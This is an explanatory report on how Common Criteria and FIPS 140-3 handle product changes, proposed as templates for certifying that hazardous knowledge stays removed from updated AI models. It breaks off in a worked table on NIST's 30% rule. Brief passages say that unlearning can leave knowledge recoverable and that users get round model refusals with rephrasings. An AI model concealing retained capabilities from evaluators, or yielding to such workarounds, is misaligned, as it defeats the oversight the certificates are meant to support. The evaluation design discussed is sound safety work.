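# Common Criteria assurance continuity and FIPS 140 revalidation as templates for AI model updates

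## What do a security certificate and a knowledge-removal certificate vouch for?

A security certificate is an independent body's statement that one version of a product met a published set of requirements when a laboratory examined it. Governments and large companies ask for certificates because few buyers can check a firewall, smart card or encryption library themselves. Two long-running certification schemes are Common Criteria, which covers information technology products in general, and FIPS 140, which covers the components that perform encryption. Because vendors keep changing their products after certification, both schemes have rules on which changes leave a certificate valid and which require new testing.

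Developers of AI models may soon need rules of the same kind. A developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model, such as how to make biological weapons, and an outside body could examine the result and certify that the knowledge is gone. The developer will then update the model, probably several times a year, and some updates may bring the knowledge back. Whether the older rules help depends first on what each kind of certificate covers.

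### Common Criteria

A Common Criteria evaluation starts with the developer choosing what to submit. This target of evaluation, or TOE, is an exact version of a product with a boundary around the parts under examination. The boundary can enclose the whole product or only some of its functions. If a router manufacturer includes the firewall but leaves out the web page for managing the router, the certificate gives a buyer no assurance about that page.

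The developer writes a Security Target, which lists the threats the product is meant to withstand, the security functions that counter them, and the assumptions under which those functions hold, for example that only trusted administrators can access the machine. Evaluators test the product against these claims, so a certificate means little to a buyer who has not read them. The Security Target also sets how deeply the evaluators examine the product, usually as an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that they examined more evidence about the design and code, but does not by itself mean that the product has stronger defences.

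A licensed laboratory evaluates the product and reports to a national evaluation authority, which supervises the laboratories in its community and issues the certificate. According to Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the certificate means that evaluators did all the work necessary to convince the authority that the target of evaluation (TOE) meets its assurance requirements, "as grounds for confidence" that it meets its security objectives. The authority has therefore found good reasons to trust the product, but the product may still have a flaw.

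Countries accept each other's certificates under a treaty-like agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Common Criteria's *News and Events* page recorded Qatar's acceptance in March 2023 as the eighteenth scheme entitled to issue certificates. The current membership list has the same eighteen issuing countries and eighteen more that accept certificates without issuing any, including the United Kingdom. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page limits recognition to assurance levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the product follows a collaborative Protection Profile, a set of requirements for one type of product written by an international technical community. A product with a level 5 certificate and no such profile is therefore recognized abroad only up to level 2.

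### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is narrower than Common Criteria. It is a Federal Information Processing Standard, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its current edition is FIPS 140-3. It sets requirements for cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption and related functions inside a boundary that the vendor defines. A module can be a complete product, such as an encrypting USB drive, or a software library in a phone. The standard has eleven areas of requirements and four security levels.

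NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. A US federal agency that has to encrypt its data must therefore use a validated module, however good the unvalidated alternatives are.

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the U.S. and Canadian governments announced in July 1995. A vendor takes its module and documentation to an accredited laboratory of its choice. The laboratory reviews the documents and source code, tests the module, and sends a report to the CMVP. CMVP reviewers question the laboratory and, if the answers satisfy them, issue a certificate and add the module to a public list. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped design or has a financial interest in.

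A sister programme tests the algorithms separately by giving the module's implementation a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with known correct answers. Encryption suits this kind of test unusually well because the standard algorithm has one right result for a given key and message. NIST warns federal buyers on its *Validated Modules* page that passing the algorithm tests does not make a module validated. The rest of the module also has to meet the standard.

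In mid-November 2026, NIST's search page for active validations listed 754 certificates. One of them, number 5446, is for Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to train and run AI models. The certificate covers only the chip's conformance to the cryptographic standard, not the models that run on it.

Vendors have an incentive to blur these limits, and NIST's FAQ restricts the terms they can use. A vendor that builds a validated module into a larger product may advertise the module but may not call the product validated, and the validation gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. "Compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements, while "validated" means that an accredited laboratory tested it and the CMVP checked the testing.

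### Why the exact version matters

Both certificates apply to the version that the evaluators examined. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026) explains that once a vendor changes the code, that portion is untested, and the CMVP can give assurances only for the configuration that the laboratory tested. The old version therefore keeps its validation while the patched version has none. This rule makes sense even for a ten-line patch, because a single wrong line in the random number generator can make every key guessable, and nobody can tell from a patch's length whether it contains such a line.

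A matching version number is not enough to show that a certificate covers a product, because software behaves differently on different machines. A FIPS 140 certificate for software also names the operational environment, which is the operating system and hardware on which the laboratory tested the module. Common Criteria likewise counts a product as changed when the same basic version moves to a new hardware or software platform. Buyers have to check the version themselves. NIST tells them that if the version on offer differs from the entry on the public list, the vendor is not offering a validated solution.

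A rule this strict is easy to follow when a product changes every few years, but much harder when fixes arrive every month. NIST describes the dilemma this creates for federal users, who are officially advised to patch promptly even though a patch may invalidate the tested configuration and validation is too slow to keep up with patches. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) concede in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have historically struggled to handle the number of modules and the faster pace of software releases. A vendor can easily be selling a newer version before the previous one is certified.

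Neither scheme requires a full re-evaluation after every change. Common Criteria separates minor changes from major ones, and FIPS 140 sorts changes into revalidation scenarios that require different amounts of testing. Neither scheme permits unreported changes. Under the NIST manual, any change made outside a validation or revalidation voids the module's validation.

### Removing knowledge from an AI model

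A language model stores knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. No one can delete its knowledge of nerve agents like an entry in a database, because that knowledge is spread across many weights and mixed with everything else. Developers have two main ways to work around this problem.

Developers can filter documents about an unwanted subject out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Or they can use unlearning, which alters a model that has already learned the subject. In a common form of unlearning, the developer continues training the model to make it perform worse on texts about the subject while preserving its performance on ordinary texts. Other methods scramble the model's internal representation of the subject.

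A filter can miss documents, and a capable model may infer part of a missing subject from related science left in the training data. Unlearning can change a model's behaviour but leave traces of the knowledge in its weights. Both differ from training a model to refuse, since a model that declines to explain a synthesis route may still contain that knowledge, and users have often found phrasings that get round a refusal.

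A removal certificate would be a statement by an independent body that specified knowledge has been removed from a specified AI model. To be useful, it would have to identify the model as precisely as a FIPS 140 certificate identifies a module. Evaluators can easily identify the weights by recording a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that in practice changes if any weight changes. The certificate would also need to define the removed knowledge, describe the tests and their pass marks, and state whether it covers the weights alone or also the system in which the developer runs them. Tests can show only that the knowledge did not appear during testing. Some researchers aim for mathematical proofs of removal, which would support a stronger claim.

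No regulator or auditor appears to issue knowledge-removal certificates as of late 2026. The CMVP certifies only cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria certificates cover the security properties of IT products. An auditor may have given a developer a private opinion under contract that knowledge was removed, but outsiders could not check which version it covers. When a developer tests its own model and announces that a subject is gone, its claim is equivalent to "compliant" in NIST's vocabulary. The removal certificate is therefore hypothetical, and its rules on updates have yet to be designed.

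### The usual kinds of update

An update, for this purpose, is any change to the certified model or to the system that serves it. Most fall into one of these groups:

- Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of chosen examples, usually to teach a task or a manner of answering.
- Quantization stores the weights in a lower-precision number format, for example 4 bits per weight where there were 16, to save memory and run faster.
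- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them.
- Continued pretraining is more training on large amounts of general text, for example to add recent events or another language.
- System changes alter what surrounds the weights: the standing instructions in the prompt, the filters that screen questions and answers, a search function, or the tools that the model can operate.

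Fine-tuning, quantization, merging and continued pretraining all produce a new weights file, so comparing hashes would reveal them. Changes to the rest of the system leave that file unchanged, but a new search function can let a model with no knowledge of a subject answer well by supplying the right documents. A certificate for the weights alone would remain true after such a change, but it could badly mislead anyone who thought it covered the whole service, much as a buyer might wrongly assume that a validated module means the whole product is validated.

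### A fictional example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has removed one hazardous subject from a model with 8 billion parameters (weights). The model answers 260 of 1,000 four-choice questions on the subject correctly, or 26%, while blind guessing would average 25%. The removal certificate requires the model to score under 30% on these questions and under 35% in a relearning test, in which evaluators give a copy of the model a fixed amount of further training on the subject and then ask the questions again.

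A score of 26% on 1,000 questions cannot be distinguished from the 25% expected by chance. The standard error, the usual measure of how much luck affects a test score, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.26 × 0.74/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between 26% and 25%. A model that guessed every answer would get 260 or more right in about one attempt out of four.

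The model may still have some of the knowledge, because the 95% interval around its score runs from about 23.3% to 28.7%. Suppose the model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly on the others, so that its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. At a score of 26%, k is a little over 1%, or 13 questions. At 28.7%, it is about 5%, or 49 questions, and the evaluators cannot rule that out. The pass mark of 30% corresponds to about 67 questions. With the mark set there, a model that has none of the knowledge would fail by chance only about once in 5,000 attempts, but a model that has a little of it can also pass.

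The relearning test addresses a different weakness: unlearning might teach a model to pick wrong letters in a quiz while the knowledge stays in its weights, and asking more questions would not reveal it. Further training tends to bring suppressed knowledge back quickly, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the start. The second pass mark is higher because even a model that never had the knowledge learns some of it from the extra training. The relearning test also takes more work than the quiz, since the evaluators must train a copy of the model before questioning it, and they would have to do so again for every update that needed re-evaluation under the certificate's rules.

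## How does Common Criteria decide whether a change needs a new evaluation?

Under Common Criteria, the developer of a certified product writes an analysis of how much of the earlier evaluation a change affects. The national evaluation authority reads the analysis and either extends the existing certificate to the new version or requires a new evaluation. This process is meant to avoid evaluating every new version from the beginning, which would mostly repeat work the laboratory had already done.

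The rules for handling changes are called assurance continuity. Common Criteria's *CCRA Supporting Documents* page lists version 3.1, dated 29 February 2024, and the Swedish Common Criteria scheme based its 2025 procedures on that version. The basic process has stayed the same since the first version in 2004, and national schemes may add their own requirements to this minimum. A developer that wants its old certificate to cover a new version must apply to the authority that oversaw the original evaluation, so it cannot look for another country that will call the change small.

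### The assurance baseline

The developer and the authority judge a change against a fixed reference, which Common Criteria version 2.2 (2021) calls the assurance baseline. The baseline is all the work the evaluators and the developer did to get the product certified, as recorded in evidence. In practice, it consists of the Security Target, design descriptions, user guidance, test records, the vulnerability analysis, and documents about how the developer builds, protects and delivers the product.

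Because the baseline consists of documents, people can measure a change by asking which documents it makes wrong or out of date. That question is easier to answer than whether the product is still secure. The answer depends on what the evaluators originally examined, which varies with the assurance level. Evaluators at level 1 do not study the source code, so the documents contain nothing about it that a code change could contradict.

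### The developer's impact analysis

The process starts when the developer changes the certified product. The change may be a patch for a flaw, an improved feature, a new feature or only a clearer manual. The developer then carries out an impact analysis, which has five steps under version 2.2:

1. Identify the certified product and all the evidence in its baseline.
2. Describe each change to the product and to the way the developer makes it, in enough detail to show what changed, though not necessarily how.
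3. Go through the assurance requirements one at a time and list the evidence that each change affects.
4. Work out how each affected document has to change, and repeat tests where necessary.
5. Conclude whether the overall effect on assurance is minor or major.

Most of the labour is in step 3. For a change to the product itself, the developer asks whether it has affected any of the following:

- the Security Target
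- the product's identifier, or the list of parts that make it up
- the functional specification, the design, or the source code and circuit diagrams
- the description of the product's security architecture
- the mapping that traces each security interface from the specification through the design to the code
- the user guidance
- the test documents, including the analysis of how much the tests cover and how deep they go
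- the vulnerability analysis

The developer also checks whether the change has affected the development environment, which means the procedures for developing, delivering, installing and repairing the product. These checks cover the records that track versions, the delivery procedures, and the instructions for accepting and installing the product safely. They also cover site security, the handling of reported flaws, the life-cycle model, the development tools and, for hardware, the manufacturing process. Several of these checks don't apply at lower assurance levels, where the developer never had to supply the evidence.

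A single change can affect some of the evidence but not all of it. Version 2.2 gives the example of a new graphical interface. If the developer delivers the new version in the same way as the old one, the delivery evidence needs no further review. It is harder to say whether the new interface has changed the documented design of the user-facing part of the product, so the developer has to compare the interface with that design. The Security Target nearly always needs editing because it contains the product's version number.

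In step 4, the developer can list the necessary document changes, with the place and reason for each, instead of rewriting every document before applying. It may also repeat a sample of the tests it supplied for the original evaluation. It has to name any new tests it wrote for the change and state their purpose, but it does not have to hand over the test scripts.

A developer may edit source code without making any of the evidence inaccurate, for example when the most detailed document in the baseline describes only the product's large subsystems. The developer then shows how it tested the change and explains why the test was adequate. The authority has no independent work to compare this explanation with, so it relies on the developer's competence and honesty more here than anywhere else in the process.

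### The impact analysis report

The developer writes all this up in an impact analysis report. Common Criteria sets out six parts:

- The introduction identifies the report, the developer, the changed product, and the exact certified version, Security Target and evaluation reports that serve as the baseline.
- The second part describes the changes to the product and the development environment.
- The third lists the affected evidence for each change.
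- The fourth briefly describes how the developer modified that evidence.
- The conclusions classify each change as minor or major, and then classify the changes taken together.
- An annex gives the title and version of every updated document, except those in which only the product's identifier has changed.

In the report's conclusions, the developer "shall" state whether each change is minor or major but only "should" give the reasons, which in standards language means that the reasons are strongly recommended but not required. For changes to the development environment, the developer has to show that they do not affect other assurance measures. An authority that finds the reasons inadequate can still ask for more, because the review normally involves consultation and continues until the authority considers the report complete and consistent.

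A developer needs this report only if it wants to keep the existing certificate. It can instead choose a new evaluation from the start, for example when too little of the old product remains for a comparison to be useful. Some developers may still summarize the changes to help the laboratory see what it can skip.

### Minor and major changes

The authority reads the report alongside the certificate, the Security Target, the public certification report and the laboratory's technical report. It then decides whether the changes are minor or major.

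A minor change has so small an effect on assurance that evaluators do not need to repeat their work independently. The developer still has to include the change in its normal regression tests, which check that a new version has not broken what worked before. A major change affects assurance enough to justify fresh work by independent evaluators. These definitions are close to circular, since whether the evaluators must repeat their work is exactly what the authority wants to know. The examples in version 2.2 do more to guide a decision:

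| What changes | Usually minor if | Usually major if |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or software outside the product boundary | The interface to the certified part stays the same | The interface changes too |
| Wording of the evidence | The edit corrects or clarifies a document | The Protection Profile demands exact compliance, and the edit touches the security objectives or the description of the environment |
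| Security Target | Only the product's name or identifier changes, or the threats and assumptions change without altering any requirement | Any security requirement changes |
| Claimed assurance requirements | No typical case | The developer adds or drops a requirement |

The boundary matters because evaluators tested the certified part with particular inputs and expectations. In the router example, the certificate covers the firewall but not the web page for managing it. If the manufacturer redesigns the page and it still sends the firewall the same commands, the evaluators' results for the firewall should still hold. If the new page sends a new kind of command, the firewall is handling something that nobody evaluated, even though its own code hasn't changed.

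Changes inside the boundary can also be minor. A developer with a level 1 certificate can alter the source code without affecting the evidence, and version 2.2 gives this as a typical minor change. At a higher level, where evaluators have read the code, the same alteration could be major. The less the evaluators examined, the more the developer can alter without a new evaluation. This is consistent, because the level 1 certificate gave little assurance about the code, but it means that a minor change can still be harmful.

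Common Criteria states that there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, because nobody can predict every change to every product. Its examples are guidelines, and each has exceptions. A bug fix can be minor, such as correcting a spelling mistake in an error message, or major, such as rewriting the routine that checks passwords.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on assurance. A change to one small part, such as a single wrong line in a random number generator, may have far-reaching effects, while a change that affects many parts of a product may have none. Renaming a product may require edits to hundreds of screens and manual pages, but the evaluators' conclusions would still hold.

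### When minor changes add up

Several changes that are minor in isolation can together have a major effect on security, and a laboratory must then evaluate the combination. Suppose a device limits how many password guesses it accepts in an hour, but its Security Target doesn't specify the limit. Five successive updates each double it. An authority might reasonably accept each doubling as minor, but after the fifth update the device allows 32 times as many guesses as the version the evaluators tested. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one would miss this total increase.

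The developer's report offers some protection, since its overall conclusion should take all the changes into account, and the developer may use earlier reports to prepare a new one. *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, the guidance from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), is more explicit. It requires a developer that has used maintenance several times to check the total change since the originally certified version as well as the difference from the last one. This rule would catch the password example once the total change became too large, although somebody still has to judge when that happens.

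CCRA's *保証継続* (2023), the Japanese translation of version 3.0 of the international rules, *Assurance Continuity*, adds a passage on series of maintained minor changes. It treats such a series as a major change because the security effects combine, and it requires a re-evaluation of the combination. The passage probably means that a series needs a re-evaluation only when its combined effect is large, since it refers back to the older example of minor changes with a major joint effect. Read literally, it would make any series of minor changes major, which would defeat the purpose of maintenance.

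### Cases from smart cards

General definitions leave a lot to judgement, so certifiers of particular products have written down how they apply them. For smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library, a series of European guidance documents, includes Common Criteria guidance from November 2017 with worked cases. The cases cover only vulnerability analysis, the part of an evaluation in which the laboratory tries to break the product. Attackers often have physical access to a smart card, so they can measure its power consumption to work out secrets (a side-channel attack) or disturb it with a laser or voltage spike to cause an error they can exploit (fault injection).

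In one case, a chip designer adds a function to one block of a chip or gives the chip another communication interface. The design code changes only slightly, but the design software then generates a new circuit and lays out all the components and wires again. The guidance treats the result as physically a new chip. Even if every function works as before, signals take different times to arrive, and the chip may leak different information or react differently to a laser. The change is major, and the laboratory has to repeat all its tests. Fine-tuning an AI model is similar, since a few hundred training examples can alter billions of weights at once.

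Whether moving an application counts as a minor or major change can depend on where it moves. If the developer moves it to another address in the same memory, the change can be minor and need no penetration tests, as long as the impact analysis finds no side effects. Moving the same unaltered code to a different type of memory is a major change, but major changes don't always require much testing. The laboratory may need only a few verification tests for this move, and it may skip even those if it has seen similar moves on similar products.

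The third case concerns the bootloader, the small program that loads other software onto the card. A functional change to it could expose the card to side-channel and fault attacks. The change is minor if the manufacturer uses the bootloader only in a secure environment and permanently blocks it before the card reaches its user. It is also minor if the bootloader is protected against these attacks, the laboratory reviews its source code, and the developer's tests show no effect on security. Without such protection, a change that involves, for example, cryptographic calculations is major, and the laboratory should consider both kinds of attack.

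The same bootloader edit can thus be minor for one card and major for another, depending on what surrounds it. In the version with the source code review, the change still counts as minor even though a laboratory does some independent work. Elsewhere, the guidance describes minor changes as the developer's job alone.

Other cases in the guidance follow the same pattern of asking what an attacker could exploit:

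| Change to the card | Class | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| New interface to the random number generator, with its source of randomness unchanged | Minor | No penetration tests |
| Change to the source of randomness | Major | Statistical tests of the output, with physical and fault tests where appropriate |
| Same chip design, made in a different factory | Typically major | At least a comparison of side-channel leakage, plus fault injection |
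| Longer keys for RSA encryption | Major | Verification tests may be enough |
| Rewritten mandatory security instruction in the manual | Major | Possibly a small set of appropriate tests |

The factory move is major even though the design is identical, because chips from two factories can leak information differently. The manual is an even clearer example of why a change's effect matters more than its size. A card may be secure only if its users follow certain instructions, so rewriting one of them can undermine the evaluation without altering the card.

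### What happens after a minor change

If the authority agrees that the changes are minor, the product goes through maintenance. The authority adds the new version to a maintenance addendum, usually an entry in its public list of certified products. The addendum gives the new version's identifier and points to its Security Target and a maintenance report. The old certificate now covers both versions, and the authority does not issue a new one. Common Criteria calls the newer version a maintained TOE.

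The public maintenance report draws on the developer's impact analysis report. It should include that report's introduction, description of the changes and list of affected evidence, though the authority may remove trade secrets. Only the developer and the authority share the complete impact analysis report. The public report need not include the developer's reasons for calling the change minor, so a buyer can learn what changed but may be unable to check those reasons.

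For example, CCEVS, the Common Criteria scheme of the United States, approved maintenance for CertAgent/Dhuma. This is software for a certification authority, an organization that issues the digital certificates computers use to recognize each other. Its Security Target follows a Protection Profile for that type of product. An update dated 7 March 2025 moved version 8.0 from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. The public report matches each manual for the earlier patch level with the one for the later. The installation guide of 30 July 2024 serves both, but the administrator guide of the same date has a new edition, dated 3 January 2025.

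These entries match steps 3 and 4 of the impact analysis. The vendor reviewed its evidence, found that the patch affected the administrator guide but not the installation guide, and revised the administrator guide. By approving maintenance, the scheme accepted the vendor's case that the patch was minor, so no laboratory had to evaluate the whole product again. Under the international rules, the vendor should have covered such a patch in its own regression tests. Buyers can use the report to find the patch level that the certificate now covers and the matching edition of each manual.

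Maintenance covers only the effect of the developer's changes on the baseline. It gives no assurance against attacks discovered after certification. Assurance against those attacks requires a re-evaluation or a re-assessment. Under version 2.2, maintenance could generally continue for only two years after the certification date, though the national scheme could lengthen or shorten that period to suit the type of product and its buyers' needs.

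### Changes to the development environment

Evaluators also examine how the developer works, because a well-designed product is of little use if someone can tamper with it before delivery. A developer may therefore have to report a change even when the product is bit-for-bit identical. The standard example is replacing the tool that tracks versions of the source code. Under Common Criteria, this change can count as minor if the developer convincingly explains why it has no follow-on effect on other assurance measures.

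Any change to the assurance measures in the development environment requires a subset evaluation by a qualified laboratory. The laboratory identifies the assurance requirements that the change affects and re-evaluates only those, in the usual way. It then writes a partial technical report that covers those requirements in as much detail as the original report. If the result satisfies the authority, the change goes into the maintenance addendum and the existing certificate stands.

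With the version-tracking tool, for example, the laboratory would check whether the developer can still reliably identify each version of the product and its parts. It would not attack the product again, because the tool does not run inside it. This works because Common Criteria divides assurance into separate requirements, each with its own evidence, so evaluators can reopen one while the findings on the others remain valid.

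### What happens after a major change

If the authority finds that a change has a major impact, it does not update the addendum, and the new version needs a re-evaluation before the authority can certify it. An authority may consider how long ago it certified the product as well as the change's effect on assurance, so even a small change to an old product can require a re-evaluation.

In a re-evaluation, the laboratory does not have to repeat its analysis of the parts of the product that have not changed. It uses the impact analysis report, if the developer wrote one, to find those parts, and it derives its new technical report from the old one. The authority then publishes a new certification report and issues a new certificate for the changed version.

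That version becomes the baseline for the developer's next changes. Minor changes start accumulating again from there, since the evaluators have now examined the combined effect of the earlier ones. Once an authority has approved the device with 32 times as many password guesses, the next update starts from that figure, and nobody has to argue about the five doublings that led to it.

In either case the authority records the reasons for its decision. These records may help the countries in the recognition arrangement keep their decisions consistent, which matters because each may rely on another's judgement of what is minor. Version 2.2 assumes that some means of ensuring this consistency exists and names a committee that would run it.

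### How the rules have changed since 2004

The rules have gone through several versions, most of which made room for cases that the earlier ones had handled badly:

| Version | Date | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2004 | Maintenance and re-evaluation, with no time limit on maintenance |
| 2.1 | June 2012 | Subset evaluation of the development environment |
| 2.2 | September 2021 | Re-assessment of unchanged products against newer attacks |
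| 3.0 | March 2023 | Maintenance possible until the baseline certificate expires |
| 3.1 | February 2024 | Adding procedures for fixing flaws can count as minor |

The first Common Criteria version had the same two routes for changed products but fewer options between them. It classed as major any change that used a procedure the evaluators had not assessed, such as a new method of delivery. Even a secure new delivery service could therefore require a re-evaluation. The first version described dropping an assurance requirement as arguably minor, but classed it as major because the result would need a new certificate, which only a re-evaluation could produce. In version 2.1, published in 2012, subset evaluation gave developers a less expensive way to change their procedures.

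The current text, CCRA's *保証継続* (2024) in its Japanese translation, differs from version 2.2 in several ways that affect ordinary updates. It no longer has the two-year limit. Since version 3.0, a developer can apply for maintenance as long as the baseline certificate is valid, and the Japanese scheme asks for applications at least three months before expiry. This gives developers more time to use the less expensive route, but it also lets more small changes build up before evaluators look at the product again. That may be why version 3.0 also added its passage on combined effects.

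Version 3.1 also lets a developer add or strengthen a claim about flaw remediation, meaning its procedures for receiving reports of flaws and distributing corrections, as a minor change. A laboratory checks the new procedures in a subset evaluation, and they must not affect the product or its design information. Any other addition to the claimed assurance requirements is still major. The exception makes sense, because requiring a re-evaluation would penalize developers for promising to repair their products.

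The rules for development sites are harder to interpret. Under CCRA version 3.1, a change is typically major if it may affect the confidentiality or integrity of the place where the developer designs or makes the product. But updates to a site's procedures and security measures can go through subset evaluation as minor changes, as can the repeat audits a site needs when its old audit expires. These rules overlap because most security measures at a site exist to protect confidentiality and integrity. An authority presumably has to decide whether a new lock or access system is equivalent to the old one or weakens the site's protection.

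The meaning of "minor" has changed. In 2004 the developer alone dealt with minor changes, and any work by a laboratory meant a re-evaluation. Under version 3.1 a minor change can involve a subset evaluation by a laboratory, and the maintenance report has to summarize the laboratory's work.

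## How does FIPS 140 sort changes to a validated module?

Under Common Criteria, the developer has to argue each case, but FIPS 140-3 lists twelve submission scenarios, and the vendor and its laboratory find the one that fits the change. The scenario determines which tests the laboratory runs, whether the module gets a new certificate number, and when the certificate leaves the Active list. If a change fits none of the revalidation scenarios, NIST treats the result as a new module and requires a full submission.

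An accredited laboratory handles every scenario, even the correction of a grammatical mistake in the module's documents. Under Common Criteria, a developer can often take a minor change straight to the national authority. Under FIPS 140-3, the vendor first checks every requirement to see whether the change affects it. The laboratory then makes its own assessment, runs the necessary tests and sends a summary of the changes to the CMVP.

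In the table below, an updated certificate keeps its number, while a new certificate gets a different one. The regression set is a list of tests that NIST publishes in advance.

| Scenario | Code changes allowed | Laboratory's tests | Certificate | Sunset date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | None | None | Updated | Unchanged |
| Vendor-affirmed environment | None | None | Updated | Unchanged |
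| Algorithm update | None | Tests of the algorithm concerned | Updated | Unchanged |
| Non-security-relevant change | Only those without effect on security | Tests of affected requirements | Updated | Unchanged |
| Environment update | Only those needed to run there | Algorithm tests and full regression set | Updated | Unchanged |
| Rebrand | Only names, logos and colours | None, after a check that the module is identical | New | Inherited |
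| Port of a chip subsystem | Only those needed to run there | Full regression set, sometimes algorithm tests | New | Inherited |
| Security-relevant update | Under 30% in each of five areas | Affected requirements, algorithm tests and full regression set | New | New, normally five years |
| Vulnerability fix | The fix and its direct consequences | Affected requirements and part of the regression set | Updated | Unchanged |
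| Algorithm transition | Those that the transition requires | Affected requirements and part of the regression set | New | Inherited |
| Physical enclosure | None | Physical security tests | Updated | Unchanged |
| Full submission | Not applicable | Everything | New | New, normally five years |

These rules come from version 2.4 of the NIST manual, dated May 2025, which NIST has since archived. In August 2026, NIST's log of guidance changes, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, still referred vendors to the manual for the rules on moving certain modules to new platforms, but a vendor planning a submission should check the edition in force.

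### Changes on paper

A vendor update covers administrative matters, such as a new contact address or a grammatical correction in the Security Policy. The Security Policy is the public document, attached to the certificate, that describes the module and how to operate it. The vendor-affirmed environment scenario changes only the Security Policy, adding platforms on which the vendor promises that the module works but no laboratory has tested it.

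An algorithm update adds a test result to the certificate for an algorithm that the vendor had previously only affirmed it implemented correctly. NIST sometimes approves a cryptographic algorithm before automated tests for it exist, and vendors can rely on affirmation in the meantime if NIST's guidance permits. Once the tests exist, new modules can rely on affirmation only during a grace period. If NIST releases the tests between July and September, for example, the grace period covers reports submitted by 31 December.

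For an algorithm update, the module must already do everything else that FIPS 140-3 requires for that algorithm, such as running a self-test. Adding a missing self-test changes the code, so the vendor needs a security-relevant update or a full submission.

### Code changes that do not affect security

A vendor can change a module's hardware, software or firmware under the non-security-relevant scenario if the change affects nothing that FIPS 140-3 counts as security relevant. The standard does not define "security", so NIST derives the meaning from the standard's general security objectives and the specific requirements that follow from them. Rewording a status message is probably not security relevant, but changing how the module erases old keys is.

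The laboratory checks this itself. The test standard breaks the requirements into assertions, which are statements that must be true of a module at a given security level, and gives the tester instructions for each one. The laboratory reviews every assertion that applies to the module and marks those the change affects. It adds any that it did not test before but now should, then runs the associated tests. NIST expects the laboratory to test at least that the module reports its new version. The laboratory does not have to repeat the algorithm tests, because it has already confirmed that the change does not affect the algorithms.

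Since December 2024 NIST has also set a minimum number of versions that the laboratory must test. Its example is a certificate for two hardware products with part numbers 10 and 20. Part 10 uses firmware components 1.0 and 2.0, while part 20 uses 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0. If the vendor changes only the shared component, from 2.0 to 2.1, the laboratory needs to test only one of the products. But if component 2.1 compiles to different binary files for the two products, the laboratory has to test both, even though the source code is the same. Any untested version comes off the certificate unless the laboratory can justify not testing it.

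For concrete cases of security relevance, the best guide is a set of tables on NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* page. NIST wrote them for hardware vendors that want to list several similar devices on one certificate, but they show how it reasons about small differences:

| Difference between two devices | Security relevant? | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GB or 1 TB hard disk | No | None; a parts list is enough |
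| Number or size of fans | No | None; a parts list is enough |
| Type or number of power supplies | Yes | Check that the device starts and passes its self-test |
| NAND or NOR flash memory | Yes | Selected tests, including the erasure of keys |
| Hard disk or solid-state drive | Yes | Complete regression testing |
| USB drive controller with a different processor core | Yes | Complete regression testing |

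A hard disk and a solid-state drive do the same job for the user, but they store firmware and secret values in different places, so the laboratory must test everything again. Two hard disks of different capacity need no tests because the number of platters, the spinning discs that hold the data, normally has no effect on security.

NIST does not let vendors extend the equivalence in these tables to entropy, the unpredictability from which a module makes its keys. The vendor and laboratory must analyse entropy separately, because some drives collect it from small disturbances in the movement of their read heads. Adding platters for extra capacity, or filling the drive with helium instead of air, affects the turbulence inside and could therefore change the randomness behind every key.

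### New platforms, names and chips

A vendor that wants to add a new operational environment to the certificate needs an environment update. The laboratory repeats the algorithm tests in that environment and runs the full regression set. If the module depends on an entropy source there, the source needs its own validation first. The CMVP then gives the same assurance for the new environment as for the original.

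The vendor may change the code only as far as the new environment requires, for example by altering compiler settings. It may not add an unrelated bug fix, even a harmless one. This restriction lets the laboratory attribute every code difference to the move to the new platform.

A rebrand applies when one company sells another's validated module under its own name. The laboratory confirms that the two modules are identical and provides the original manufacturer's written approval, which must state who controls the code and who is responsible for later updates. The new vendor can change names, logos and colours. The rebranded module must keep at least one of the original environments and cannot add new ones, so selling it for another platform requires an environment update after the rebrand.

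Porting a chip subsystem, a self-contained block of cryptographic circuitry, to another chip is more demanding. Even after verifying that the block has no security-relevant changes, the laboratory runs the full regression set on the finished chip. It also repeats the algorithm tests if the designer has recompiled the block's circuit design for a differently configured part. The European smart card guidance calls for similar caution with newly generated circuit layouts.

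Vendors can combine scenarios only where NIST explicitly permits it. For example, a vendor that ports a subsystem and then wants to rebrand it has to make two submissions. The second has to wait until the first is finished, because NIST does not accept a revalidation of a module that is still in the queue. Security-relevant updates, however, can include changes from any other revalidation scenario.

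### The 30% rule

A vendor that changes security-relevant parts of a module can use the update scenario if it has changed less than 30% of them. NIST counts the changes separately in five areas:

- security functions, meaning the approved or allowed algorithms
- sensitive security parameters, such as keys and passwords, whose disclosure or alteration could weaken the module
- approved security services, the operations that the module offers its users, such as encrypting a file
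- self-tests
- security states, the conditions that the module can be in according to a formal description of its behaviour, such as waiting for a password or stopped by an error

In each area, the laboratory divides the number of changed items by the total. In NIST's example, a vendor has changed 2 of a module's 10 approved services, or 20%. The CMVP receives the ratio for each area, and none may exceed 30%. The laboratory must also explain why the changes stay within the limit, and the CMVP can disagree and demand a full submission.

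Suppose a vendor makes the following changes to an invented module:

| Area | Items | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Sensitive security parameters | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Approved services | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Self-tests | 15 | 1 | 7% |
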